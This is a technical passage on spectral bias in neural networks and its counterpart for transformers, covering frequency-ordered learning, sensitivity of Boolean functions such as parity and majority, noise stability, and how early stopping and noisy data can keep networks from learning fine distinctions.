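A second explanation is that smooth neurons contain little high frequency, so adjusting one changes the network's output mostly at low frequencies. For the neuron tanh(wx), the amount of frequency k is proportional to 1/sinh(πk/(2w)), which falls exponentially once k is larger than w. With w = 1, the neuron has only 0.18% as much of frequency 5 as of frequency 1. With w = 10, its curve is close to a jump and the figure is 18%. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that the usual order disappeared when they made the initial weights about a hundred times larger.

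Rahaman and colleagues did the corresponding analysis for ReLU networks of any width and depth. The graph of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at creases. With d inputs, its frequency content falls as 1/k^(d+1) in almost all directions, but only as 1/k² in directions at right angles to a crease. The steepness of the pieces also limits the high-frequency content, and steep pieces need large parameters, which gradient descent builds up gradually. In their experiments, the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. Their analysis also shows that the rate at which training can change the component at frequency k falls as a power of k, with an exponent between 1 and d that depends on the direction.

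The two explanations are closely related because the kernel is a sum of products of the slopes ∂f/∂θₚ. If these slopes vary smoothly with the input, the kernel has small eigenvalues at high frequencies. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the eigenvalues fall as a power of k for ReLU and exponentially for smoother activation functions such as tanh. If they fell as e^(−k), a wave of frequency 10 would take about 8,100 times as long to fit as a wave of frequency 1, compared with 100 times under the k² law.

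The analysis by Rahaman and colleagues has the advantage of not needing a fixed kernel or infinite width. But it gives only an upper limit on how fast a component changes, so it can't be used to predict when the network will have learned a given frequency. It also assumes that the network's output is zero outside a bounded region, which Basri and colleagues call a strong assumption.

### Components that are slow and components that are out of reach

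A model may also lack a high frequency because it cannot represent it, however long training lasts. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, separate this case from slow learning. They study models of the form

h(x) = c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + … + cₙφₙ(x),

in which the functions φ stay fixed and gradient descent adjusts only the coefficients c. A very wide network in the lazy regime behaves like such a model, with the slopes ∂f/∂θₚ at the start of training as its fixed functions.

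A frequency's capacity is the share of that wave the model can represent, and its speed is the average eigenvalue of that share. The error at a frequency contributes to its own reduction at a rate equal to the capacity multiplied by the speed. A low rate can therefore mean that the model learns the wave slowly, or that it quickly learns the small part it can represent and then stops. Under suitable conditions, a fixed model of this kind provably leaves sufficiently high frequencies almost untouched throughout training.

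Gradient descent on such a model does not always learn low frequencies first. Suppose the fixed functions are sin(x) and sin(10x). With equal amplitudes, they have equal eigenvalues, and training fits both at the same rate. If we replace sin(10x) with 0.1·sin(10x), its eigenvalue falls by a factor of 100 and training fits it second. If we shrink sin(x) instead, training fits sin(10x) first. Wang and Gu tested the equal-amplitude case with waves of up to 20 cycles in one, two and three dimensions, and the error at every frequency fell by exactly 1% per step.

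The usual order, with smooth components fitted first, returned in their experiments with other fixed functions. They trained a model made of 64 polynomials on the sum of two waves, one completing half a cycle over the interval and the other nine and a half. After 6 steps, the model's fit to the slow wave was within 10% of the best it could achieve. The fast wave took 111 steps to reach the same point. A model made of waves whose heights decreased with frequency took 8 steps for the slow wave and 47 for the fast one.

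According to these results, the bias comes from the functions that a model combines and their relative sizes. Standard networks fit low frequencies before high ones because their neurons respond weakly at high frequencies. Wang and Gu leave for future work models whose functions change during training, as they do in most practical networks.

### When the kernel changes during training

Mathematicians can sometimes guarantee a nearly fixed kernel only at impractically large widths. For deep networks, a 2020 theorem by Basri and colleagues requires a width that grows as the 24th power of the number of examples. For a thousand examples, that means about 10⁷² neurons in each layer, before counting the theorem's other factors. Yet networks with 256 neurons per layer followed the k² law, so the requirement is probably much stricter than necessary for simple targets. This may not hold for larger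 networks on harder tasks.

In practical networks, the representation and the kernel both change during training, according to *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026). The paper describes earlier work which found that the kernel's leading directions, those with the largest eigenvalues, come to align with the target. A component that starts with a small eigenvalue may then gain a larger one and be learned sooner than the initial kernel predicts.

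*Spectral Reach* (2026) reports evidence of such a gain. In its comparison, models that can change their representation learn components with small eigenvalues that models with a frozen representation do not. The paper treats the change in the kernel as a secondary cause, because learning these components also requires the remaining error to be concentrated in them.

Networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, sometimes show grokking, in which they fit the training examples early but begin to answer new ones correctly much later. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports Lin's finding that the leading directions of trained networks' kernels match families of waves suited to the task, and that this match changes as grokking proceeds.

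Some researchers define spectral bias more broadly, as a tendency to learn the kernel's leading eigenfunctions first. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) uses this definition and proves the tendency for deep, convolutional and residual networks in the lazy regime, including on inputs outside the training set. Under this definition, a network could stay biased throughout training even if the functions it learns most easily stop being low-frequency waves of the raw input. A rule that varies abruptly with the input could then become easy to learn.

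No general formula replaces exp(−λt) once the kernel changes. *A Generalized Spectral Framework to Explain Neural Scaling and Compression Dynamics* (2025) concludes from earlier work that the law varies with the architecture, scaling and training settings. The learning times in the table are therefore reliable for very wide networks and a fair approximation for small ones on simple targets. Basri and colleagues leave open how far those times apply to large practical systems.

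## Sensitivity: the counterpart for text and other discrete inputs

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Unlike dates, tokens have no natural order, and nothing lies halfway between "invoice" and "yesterday", so frequency in the usual sense doesn't apply. For sequences of separate symbols, researchers usually replace frequency with sensitivity, which counts the single-symbol changes that would alter the output.

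The theory mainly concerns transformers, the network design behind current language models, and mostly simplifies tokens to bits, which take only two values. In each layer, every position collects information from the other positions through attention, which takes a weighted average over them, and this averaging matters a great deal.

### Sensitivity and average sensitivity

For a function f of N bits, the sensitivity at an input x is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes f(x). The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ᴺ inputs.

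The parity of three bits is whether the number of ones is even or odd. Flipping any bit changes it, so its sensitivity is 3 at every input. Majority returns the more common bit. At 000 and 111, no single flip changes the majority, so the sensitivity is 0. At each of the other six inputs, such as 110, flipping either of the two matching bits changes it, so the sensitivity is 2. The average sensitivity of majority is (2·0 + 6·2)/8 = 1.5. A function that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every input.

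With N bits, the average sensitivity of parity is N, and that of "copy the first bit" is still 1. For majority, it grows only as the square root of N. According to *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of lecture notes, it approaches √(2N/π), which is about 8 for 100 bits and about 80 for 10,000. Flipping one bit can change the majority only when the input is close to a tie, and then about half of the possible flips change it.

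A function therefore has high sensitivity only if many positions each affect its output. A function can depend completely on one token and still have low sensitivity. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses a path-finding task in which one token specifies the destination. Changing that token changes the whole answer, but that one token adds little to the task's sensitivity.

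### The link to frequency

To connect sensitivity with frequency, write each bit as 1 or −1. Fourier–Walsh analysis then splits any function of the bits into products of bits, much as ordinary Fourier analysis splits a curve into waves:

f(x) = Σ λ_P · χ_P(x),

where P runs over all sets of positions, χ_P(x) is the product of the bits in P, and λ_P is the weight of that product. The number of bits in P, written |P|, is the degree of the term, and it takes the place of frequency. The calculation of each weight is the same as for a Fourier coefficient, with an average over all inputs in place of the area.

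Parity of three bits is the single term x₁x₂x₃, with weight 1 and degree 3. Majority is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every term that contains xᵢ and leaves the others alone. The average squared change in f is therefore four times the sum of the squared weights of those terms. If f takes only the values 1 and −1, each change of output contributes a squared change of 4, so the chance that flipping bit i matters equals the sum of those squared weights. Adding this up over all positions counts each term once for every bit in it, which gives

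average sensitivity = Σ λ_P² · |P|.

For majority, the three terms of degree 1 contribute ¼ each and the term of degree 3 contributes ¾, so the total is again 1.5. The squared weights of a function with outputs of 1 and −1 add up to 1, so its average sensitivity is the average degree of its terms, weighted by their squared weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, accordingly describe a bias toward low sensitivity as the analogue of spectral bias for sequences.

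Average sensitivity can be misleading for a rule with a rare exception. Suppose the file program refuses a request only when ten particular bits all have certain values. If all inputs are equally likely, one request in 1,024 is refused. A refused request has a sensitivity of 10, a request one flip away from being refused has a sensitivity of 1, and all others have 0. The average is 20/1,024, or about 0.02, far below the average for copying a single bit.

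The score is low because the rule is almost constant, but the exception itself is not smooth. The 1,023 non-constant terms, each a product of some of the ten bits, all have weights of the same size, just as waves of every frequency have the same size in an infinitely narrow spike. The average degree of these terms is about 5. A bias toward low average sensitivity would hardly penalise the exception, because the whole rule's score is low, but a bias that slowed each high-degree term separately would delay it.

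### Experiments on transformers

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. They first gave both designs random parameters and measured how often flipping a single bit of the input changed the output, mostly on 20-bit strings. A function chosen at random from all possible functions scores about one half. Both designs scored lower, and transformers scored much lower than LSTMs when the parameters were drawn from a wide range. With the starting values commonly used in practice, both scored low and the gap was smaller.

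They then trained both designs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. The labels follow no rule, so a network's outputs on other strings reflect its own bias. Sensitivity rose during training in both designs, much as networks in earlier experiments learned low frequencies before high ones. Once both had fitted every label, the transformers had learned less sensitive functions than the other networks.

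Sensitivity also rose during training on two collections of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. But the transformers did not consistently end at lower sensitivity than the LSTMs, which Bhattamishra and colleagues list as evidence against their hypothesis. The evidence that transformers end at lower sensitivity is stronger for bit strings than for text.

Parity gave the clearest contrast between transformers and LSTMs. With 30,000 training strings of 40 bits, transformers struggled to fit parity or predict it on new strings, while LSTMs learned it easily. An LSTM needs to remember only whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The results reversed when the label was the parity of only four of the 40 bits. Transformers predicted new strings well, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs memorised the training strings but did little better than chance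 on new ones.

The four-bit rule has an average sensitivity of 4, compared with 40 for full parity. The rule is still intricate, since no relevant bit gives any information about the label without the other three. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the bias toward low sensitivity does not directly explain why transformers learn this rule. Transformers also have trouble with larger rules of this kind, and the researchers could not get good results with five relevant bits out of 100.

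Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues extended the measure to images and text in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (2025). They added a little noise to one image patch or one token's embedding and recorded how often the prediction changed. Transformers were less sensitive than three other architectures on images and less sensitive than LSTMs on text. The less sensitive models were also more accurate on corrupted images.

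A function that uses few tokens often has low sensitivity too, so the bias might be toward using few tokens rather than toward low sensitivity. To test this, Vasudeva and colleagues built sequences with two cues to the label. The first was a rare token that always matched the label, and the second was which of two groups of common tokens appeared more often. In one dataset, a model that used the rare token would have a sensitivity of 0, against 0.29 for a model that used the common ones. A small attention model learned the rare token. In another dataset, the figures were 0.034 for the rare token and 0 for the common ones, and the model learned the common ones. It learned the cue with lower sensitivity each time, even when this meant using more tokens.

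The same paper connects sensitivity with the neural tangent kernel. For a very wide transformer with a simplified form of attention, the kernel between two bit strings depends only on how many bits they share, so products of bits are its eigenfunctions. The degree of an eigenfunction is the number of bits in the product. Eigenvalues never increase with degree within the even degrees or within the odd degrees. This is a weak form of spectral bias, because successive eigenvalues may be equal and the theorem does not compare even degrees with odd ones.

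### Why sensitive functions are easy to miss

A transformer can represent parity. As Hahn and Rofin recount, David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed one that does in 2022, by hand, but gradient descent did not find such a solution in practice. Hahn and Rofin explain this failure by looking at the parameter settings near such a solution.

Averaging makes parity hard to compute on long inputs. In an average over N positions, a single bit counts for roughly 1/N, so flipping one bit has little effect when N is large. To compute parity, the network has to turn this small effect into a complete reversal of the output. It can do so with large parameters or with layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts the mean from the numbers at one position and divides by their standard deviation. If the numbers are almost equal, the division magnifies the tiny differences between them.

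For example, layer normalisation turns the pair (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1), and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), so changing each number by 0.002 reverses the result. If a slight change in the parameters adds 0.1 to the first number in both cases, the pairs become (0.101, −0.001) and (0.099, 0.001). Normalisation turns both into (1, −1), so the flip no longer changes the result. The high sensitivity to the input required the two numbers to be nearly equal, and a small change in the parameters is enough to separate them.

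Hahn and Rofin prove that this always happens on long inputs. They measure sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all parameters shift slightly in a random direction. For a function with outputs of 1 and −1, and however small the shift, sharpness on long enough inputs is at least about

average sensitivity / N,

apart from a correction that is tiny for wide networks. For parity this equals 1, which is also the average squared error of a model that always outputs 0 and so gives no information. For majority and "copy the first bit" the ratio falls toward zero as N grows, so the theorem implies no such fragility.

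The parameter settings that compute parity on long inputs are thus isolated from one another, and a random start is unlikely to be near one. Settings close to one of them may work on short strings but fail on longer ones, which fits the repeated finding that transformers trained on short parity problems do not generalise to longer ones. Rahaman and colleagues found the high-frequency waves of ReLU networks similarly fragile.

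Hahn and Rofin tested the theory by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with string length. For computing the majority, copying the first bit and averaging the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In the networks that learned parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped as the loss suddenly fell.

They also trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using only 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs, so the data did not determine the outputs for the rest. The networks' predictions on the remaining inputs produced a less sensitive function than the original, and sensitivity was lower with fewer training examples. New transformers trained on all 1,024 inputs had lower sharpness when they learned the function the first networks produced than when they learned the original.

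Hahn and Rofin state several limits of the theorem. It concerns functions with a single output, as inputs grow ever longer. It covers encoders, in which each position can draw on the whole input, whereas models that generate text usually draw only on earlier positions. It describes the loss around a solution and does not cover the path that training takes. The difficulty with sensitive functions disappears when a transformer writes out intermediate steps, because each step then has low sensitivity. Some of the difficulty also depends on the standard design, since Teney, Jiang and colleagues (*Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, 2026) sped up learning on arithmetic tasks by changing the network's nonlinear functions.

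### The whole sensitivity profile

Average sensitivity does not distinguish a function that is slightly sensitive everywhere from one that is very sensitive at a few inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the sensitivity profile, which is the number of inputs at each sensitivity level. With three bits, "copy the first bit" has eight inputs with sensitivity 1, while majority has two with sensitivity 0 and six with sensitivity 2. Majority has the higher average, but it also has inputs where no single bit flip changes the output.

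Kövér and colleagues consider a transformer with parameters drawn at random from a bounded region, and require its output to stay a fixed margin away from the boundary between the two answers. They prove that, with probability 1, such a transformer has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the number of values the network keeps at each position and L is the number of layers.

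The proof again depends on layer normalisation. To magnify one flip strongly, the parameters must make all D values at some position nearly equal, and the settings that do this occupy a very small part of the parameter space. Longer inputs need more magnification, so that part shrinks as N grows. If the network is wide enough for its depth, the part shrinks so fast that a random setting falls inside it at only finitely many lengths. At all other lengths, a flip changes the output by less than the margin requires.

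Parity and "copy the first bit" have no inputs of sensitivity 0. The parameter settings that keep computing them as inputs grow without limit therefore have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in parameter space, just as a line takes up no area in a square. The theorem does not apply to majority, because most of its inputs have sensitivity 0. Kövér and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the settings for majority take up some volume.

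| Function | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity 0 | At unlimited length | Trained on 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | N | None | Measure zero | Not learned |
| Copy the first bit | 1 | None | Measure zero | Learned perfectly |
| Majority | About 0.8√N | Most | Not ruled out | Learned perfectly |

The bias toward low sensitivity comes from the transformer, not from low-sensitivity functions being more numerous. Kövér and colleagues checked this by considering a function that assigns each input an answer by coin toss. An input then has sensitivity 0 with probability 2⁻ᴺ, because all N of its neighbours must share its answer. There are 2ᴺ inputs, so the expected number with sensitivity 0 is one, and the chance of having at least one is about 63%. For a random transformer on long enough inputs, that chance is 100%, and the number of inputs with sensitivity 0 keeps growing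 with length.

In experiments with 100-bit strings, most inputs to randomly initialised transformers had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it. The last column of the table shows the results of training on 10,000 strings. "Copy the first bit" is the important case because the theorem rules it out at unlimited length, yet every trained model learned it perfectly.

The theorem may take effect only for very long inputs. For a network with the shape of Llama 7B, an early open language model with 4,096 values per position and 32 layers, the exponent is about 59. N⁵⁹ exceeds the number of N-bit strings until N reaches about 535, so the guaranteed count cannot hold for shorter inputs. The proof does not show how much longer the inputs must be.

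The theorem above assumes that layer normalisation has no small constant in its denominator, but standard software adds one to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, one flip has an effect of at most order 1/N, so only constant functions keep their margin at unlimited length. This widens the gap between theory and practice, because it rules out even majority, which transformers learn reliably at practical lengths.

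### Disturbing every token at once

Average sensitivity measures the effect of changing one position at a time. Real inputs can differ in many places, so another way to measure simplicity is to disturb all positions at once. If each bit flips independently with a small probability ε, the chance that the output changes is close to ε times the average sensitivity, as *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) explains. At higher rates, this approximation can fail. When each bit of a very long input has a 5% chance of flipping, the output of "copy the first bit" changes 5% of the time, and the output of parity changes about half the time. Majority's output changes about 14% of the time, by a formula in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010). This figure stays the same as the input gets longer, although majority's average sensitivity grows without limit.

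Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose a measure of this kind for language models. Noise stability is the average of f(X)·f(Y), where X and Y are two versions of an input with correlation ρ between them. For bits it equals

Σ λ_P² · ρ^|P|,

so each term counts for less as its degree rises. With three bits and ρ = 0.9, "copy the first bit" scores 0.9, majority about 0.86 and parity about 0.73. The same formula works for real-valued inputs if certain polynomials replace the products of bits. This answers one of the researchers' objections to average sensitivity, which has no natural definition for the lists of real numbers that a language model computes with.

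They also object that average sensitivity poorly describes how language models use their input. They ran GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma on sequences of 256 tokens and measured each token's influence by the slope of the output with respect to that token. Only five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. A theorem that links low average sensitivity to dependence on few inputs allows up to 1,024 such tokens.

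That comparison is weaker than it looks, since at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of the total influence. It is still informative, because five tokens at that level account for at least half of the total. Every token had some influence, and the first and last had the most. Vasudeva and colleagues, who counted changed predictions instead of measuring slopes, had found transformers about equally sensitive to all tokens, so the result depends partly on how sensitivity is measured.

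Haris and colleagues also compared how tightly average sensitivity and noise stability limit the high-degree part of a model's function. A function with average sensitivity I can have at most I/15 of its weight at degree 15 or above. If a function's noise stability at ρ = 0.9 is 99% of its total weight, at most about 1.3% of the weight can lie at those degrees. The limit from noise stability was nearly ten times lower than the one from average sensitivity for RoBERTa, six times lower for GPT-2, and two to three times lower for BERT and Gemma. Both are upper limits, so the actual high-degree weight may be lower.

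Finally, they added a term to the training loss that rewards stable outputs. On modular addition, the steps needed to generalise fell from about 4,500 to 3,300. On a collection of Wikipedia text, a model reached high accuracy on new text in about 75% fewer steps. Strengthening the bias helped on these tasks, which suggests that predicting ordinary text needs little high-degree structure. These results are weaker evidence about the rare passages where the next word depends on a fine distinction.

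### What the theorems imply for finite, trained models

The measure-zero theorem applies to randomly drawn parameters, but training does not draw parameters at random. Kövér and colleagues argue that the result still applies to trained networks, because Bayesian learning never assigns probability to a region that had none at the start, and because other work links the functions networks learn to the volume of parameter settings that produce them. But gradient descent can approach a target that has no volume. In the one-parameter example f(x) = wx, the correct setting is the single point w = 2, and training moves w directly toward it.

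Training gets close to that point without reaching it exactly. Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that getting close is not good enough for parity on long inputs, but it gives no reason to expect trouble with "copy the first bit". Together, the two results make a stronger case against learning parity than either does alone, and they leave the case against copying one bit much weaker.

When the input length is fixed, however, a parameter setting that gives the right answers on all 100-bit strings with some margin will still do so after a small enough change, so such settings occupy a nonzero volume. The volume falls to zero only when the same setting must work at unlimited lengths. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers could learn even the parity function on short inputs, up to 20 bits.

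The evidence from discrete inputs therefore suggests that transformers have trouble with functions where changing any one of many positions reverses the answer, not with fine distinctions in general. A rule that depends on only one or a few tokens has low average sensitivity, however drastic their effect, and transformers often learn such rules. The file rule is closer to this kind than to parity, because it depends on the leaving date and today's date and on almost nothing else in the request.

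At practical input lengths, the bias has its clearest effect when the data fit more than one function, as in Hahn and Rofin's experiment with partly labelled functions. It can also matter when the data are unreliable. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that transformers trained on corrupted inputs often learn a less sensitive function than the true one.

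## Late, undetermined or replaced: three ways to miss a fine distinction

Saying that a network has "underlearned" a fine distinction can mean three things. Let f be the target function and g the function the trained network computes, which ignores the distinction.

If f fits the training data better than g and training is still moving the network toward f, the failure is a delay, and more training on the same data fixes it.

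The distinction between f and g is underdetermined if both fit the training data equally well. Further training then doesn't help, because there is no error to remove. Fixing this requires adding training examples on which f and g disagree.

The fine distinction is replaced if f fits the data better than g but training has settled on g. More training does not help, and more data helps only if it outweighs whatever keeps the network at g.

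Diagnosing a failure starts with the training examples that depend on the distinction. If there are none, or if the network gets them right and fails only on new ones, the data don't determine the distinction. If the network gets them wrong, only longer training can show whether the failure is a delay or a replacement. In one run by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, an image classifier began to follow a wave in its labels only around the 150th pass through the data, so anyone who stopped at the 100th could have mistaken a delay for a replacement. A loss that has practically stopped falling doesn't rule out a delay, because high-frequency error can still remain.

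### A narrow band and a fast wave

Suppose the target equals 1 for every input between 0 and 1 except in a band of width 0.01, where it equals 0. A network that always outputs 1 has an average squared error of only 0.01.

With 50 evenly spaced training points, the gap between neighbours is 0.02, so a randomly placed band of width 0.01 falls between two points half the time. "Always 1" then fits the data perfectly, and no amount of training will produce the band. If a point does land in the band, underdetermination can make the learned band too wide. The data fit a dip of any width up to 0.04, and a network that joined neighbouring points with straight lines would output less than one half over a width of 0.02, twice the true width.

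With 1,000 training points, about ten fall in the band, so "always 1" is now wrong on those examples, and the band's edges are known to within 0.001. A network that still gives this answer early in training may just be late. Under the k² law, its output in the band takes about 320 time units to pass one half, while the lowest-frequency wave takes 4.6 to reach 1% error. It would be a case of replacement if the network kept answering 1 however long it trained.

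A wave that completes 50 cycles over the same interval is as fine as the band, since each half-cycle is 0.01 wide. But it affects the answer almost everywhere, and a network that ignores it has a squared error of 0.5. Too few data can also hide the wave, through aliasing. At 50 evenly spaced points it looks like a flat line, and more than 100 points are needed to determine it. Xu and colleagues call the frequencies that a training set can determine its effective frequency range. Beyond that range, networks tend to keep the high-frequency components of their output small, which is correct only if the target's are small too.

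Changing the height of the wave or the depth of the band separates the obstacles further:

| Target | Share of inputs affected | Squared error if ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Wave of 50 cycles, height 1 | Nearly all | 0.5 |
| Wave of 50 cycles, height 0.1 | Nearly all | 0.005 |
| Band where the target drops from 1 to 0 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Band where the target drops from 1 to −9 | 1% | 1 |

All four targets need high frequencies, but only the bands are rare, and only the two in the middle are cheap to ignore. High frequency, rarity and low cost are therefore separate obstacles. (Cost here means the average error in training, not the harm that a mistake might do later.)

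Low cost can hold up learning by itself. Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, trained networks to predict the later shape of a wave from its initial shape. They wrote each answer as a sum of fixed patterns, called modes, and had the network supply only the coefficients. The loss multiplies the error in each coefficient by the square of the mode's size, so a mode a tenth as large counts for a hundredth as much. (In the networks discussed earlier, a wave's height did not affect its learning time, but there the network had to produce the height itself.)

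Plain gradient descent improved only the ten or so largest modes, and on the small ones the network did worse than outputting zero. When Heinlein and Taraz weighted all modes equally, the network fitted every mode on the training data, but on new data its small modes were hardly better than zero. The small modes were therefore both learned late and poorly determined by the training data. An intermediate weighting gave the lowest test error. The Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter, improved about 30 modes on both training and new data without reweighting the modes.

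### What could cause replacement

In a very wide network trained by plain gradient descent, every component of the training error with a positive eigenvalue λ eventually vanishes. In this setting, spectral bias can therefore delay a fine distinction, or affect which function the network learns when several fit the data equally well, but it cannot cause the distinction to be replaced.

A penalty on complexity can prevent a network from fully learning a fine distinction, however long it trains. If the loss includes a penalty of strength μ on the size of the function, as measured by the kernel, training converges to a share λ/(λ + μ) of each component, where λ is the component's kernel eigenvalue. With μ = 0.01 and eigenvalues of 1/k² at frequency k, the network learns 99% of the slowest wave but only 4% of a wave of frequency 50. The eigenvalues grow with the number of examples, so enough data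 will overcome a penalty of fixed strength. The description-length account by Marty and colleagues also implies that enough data will overcome the penalty.

Training can also get stuck. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, a 2024 paper, proves this for data from a linear model and networks with far more neurons than examples. If such a network starts from small parameters and the number of examples exceeds a certain threshold, it converges to the ordinary least-squares fit and stays there, although it could reach a lower training loss with a nonlinear function. Having more examples thus prevents a closer fit to the training data, but the simpler function the network learns generalises well.

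Some results that look like replacement are cases of underdetermination. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph in every training image. Images in one class always showed a zero and a car, and images in the other always showed a one and a truck. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their predictions. Using larger networks, adding regularisation and combining several networks made no difference. But the digit predicted every label, so the networks could fit the data without using the photograph. More images of the same kind would not have helped, because the networks would have needed images in which the digit and the photograph pointed to different labels.

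### Stopping early

Early stopping means ending training when the error on separate examples stops falling. At time t, the network has learned a share 1 − exp(−λt) of a component with eigenvalue λ, so stopping leaves out most of any component whose eigenvalue is well below 1/t. This has nearly the same effect as a penalty of strength 1/t. Stopping makes the delay in learning these components permanent, which is useful if they are mostly noise.

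Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. In the noisy sine experiment by Xu and colleagues, the noise on 300 training points had a variance of 0.01. A network that fits all 300 independent components of such data fits all the noise, while one that fits only the ten lowest-frequency components fits a thirtieth of it. If the target lies within those ten, the network can stop there without losing any of the target.

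The same procedure can erase the narrow band. Suppose the labels at the 1,000 points carry noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Fitting any one frequency of the band removes at most 0.0002 of squared error but adds about 0.0005 of noise. A method that smooths the whole interval equally does best if it keeps less than 30% of each wave, and its output in the band then falls only to about 0.75, which rounds to 1. Yet the ten labels in the band average about 0 and the others about 1, a gap of more than six standard errors. This is clear evidence of the band, and a method that searched for narrow bands would find it, so here smoothing does produce replacement. The 50-cycle wave easily survives the same noise because all of its squared size of 0.5 lies at one frequency, where the noise is a thousand times smaller.

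Early stopping also fails to remove smooth noise. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes cleaning a photograph by training a network to reproduce the noisy version and stopping before it fits the noise. The method works because such networks fit the photograph's coarse detail first, but they fit any coarse noise along with it. In other tasks, the fine detail matters. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) looked for such tasks among tabular data, regression, shortcut learning and algorithmic problems, and found some where the usual bias of ReLU networks is not the best one.

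Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, can learn to produce good images before they start copying their training images. Part of the function they are trained to fit is smooth and nearly the same for any large sample of images. The rest has high frequencies and is specific to the training images, so a model that fits it too will reproduce those images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces. The models produced good faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copying began after about 300 steps per photograph, or around step 300,000 for 1,000 photographs and step 3 million for 10,000. Stopping after step 100,000 but before copying began gave new faces of good quality. Models that trained for longer began to copy, so they do eventually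 fit the high-frequency part.

Large networks may not need early stopping even when many labels are wrong. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained classifiers on 2,800 pictures of cats, 2,800 of dogs, and 1,400 of cars randomly labelled as cats or dogs. In small or shallow models, and in models with fixed features, the error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the model fitted the cars. In larger and deeper convolutional networks it hardly rose, and the best test results came after the network had fitted every car's random label. The pattern also held with a different loss function, with altered copies of the pictures, and with random labels on cats and dogs instead of cars.

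Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that a model with a fixed kernel can behave this way. Their kernel has a shared part, which carries a correction from one input to others, and a local part, which changes the output almost only at the training input. If the local part is strong enough, the model fits the random labels with isolated spikes that barely affect new inputs, and stopping early does not help. At one balance between the two parts, the fully trained model has a lower test error than a model with any other kernel of this type, no matter when that model's training stops. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not explain how deep networks come to behave similarly.

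These networks learned 1,400 arbitrary exceptions, which is strong evidence that training does not generally replace rare, irregular labels with a smooth rule. But a network that fits an exception at one training input may not apply it to similar new inputs.

### Transformers trained on corrupted inputs

The transformers that learned a less sensitive function than the true one look like a case of replacement. Peters and colleagues drew random strings of bits, computed the correct label for each string, and flipped each bit with a fixed probability. They trained the models on the corrupted strings with the original labels, then tested whether the models had learned the rule for uncorrupted strings. This is like training the file program on requests with mistyped dates but the right decisions.

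For several rules, the researchers trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each flip rate, with random starting parameters and varied settings. Three of the rules output the majority of three or five relevant bits in strings of 20 to 50 bits, and the models trained on 2,000 strings. At modest flip rates, the median transformer came close to the best possible accuracy and beat the best LSTM. Many transformers and LSTMs failed to learn another rule, the parity of four bits out of 20. With corrupted inputs, transformers sometimes learned it, but LSTMs almost never did.

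Parity and odd majority are unusual because applying the true rule to a corrupted string is also the best way to predict its original label. The best prediction is the likelier label after averaging over every original string that could have produced the corrupted one, weighted by probability. If we write the rule as a sum of products of bits, this averaging multiplies each term of degree d by (1 − 2p)^d, where p is the flip rate, and the prediction is the sign of the result. Parity has only one term, so shrinking it does not change its sign. For a majority of an odd number of bits, the sign also stays the same for every string.

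Most rules combine terms of several degrees. The averaging shrinks the high-degree terms most, which can change the best prediction. Suppose the file program should refuse only when two particular bits are both 1. At a flip rate of 30%, a corrupted string with 1s in both places had them there originally with probability 0.7², or 0.49. "Share" is then the better guess even for these strings, so the best predictor never refuses. If refusal requires ten particular bits to be 1, a flip rate of 7% is enough to produce the same result.

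Peters and colleagues prove that, for a random function of many bits, the best predictor is on average less sensitive than the function itself. A random function of N bits has an average sensitivity of about N/2. Their formula puts the best predictor's sensitivity at about 0.43N for a flip rate of 10%, 0.34N for 20% and 0.24N for 30%. They found no exceptions among several million random functions of five to eight bits, but they did find a weighted vote of six bits that is an exception.

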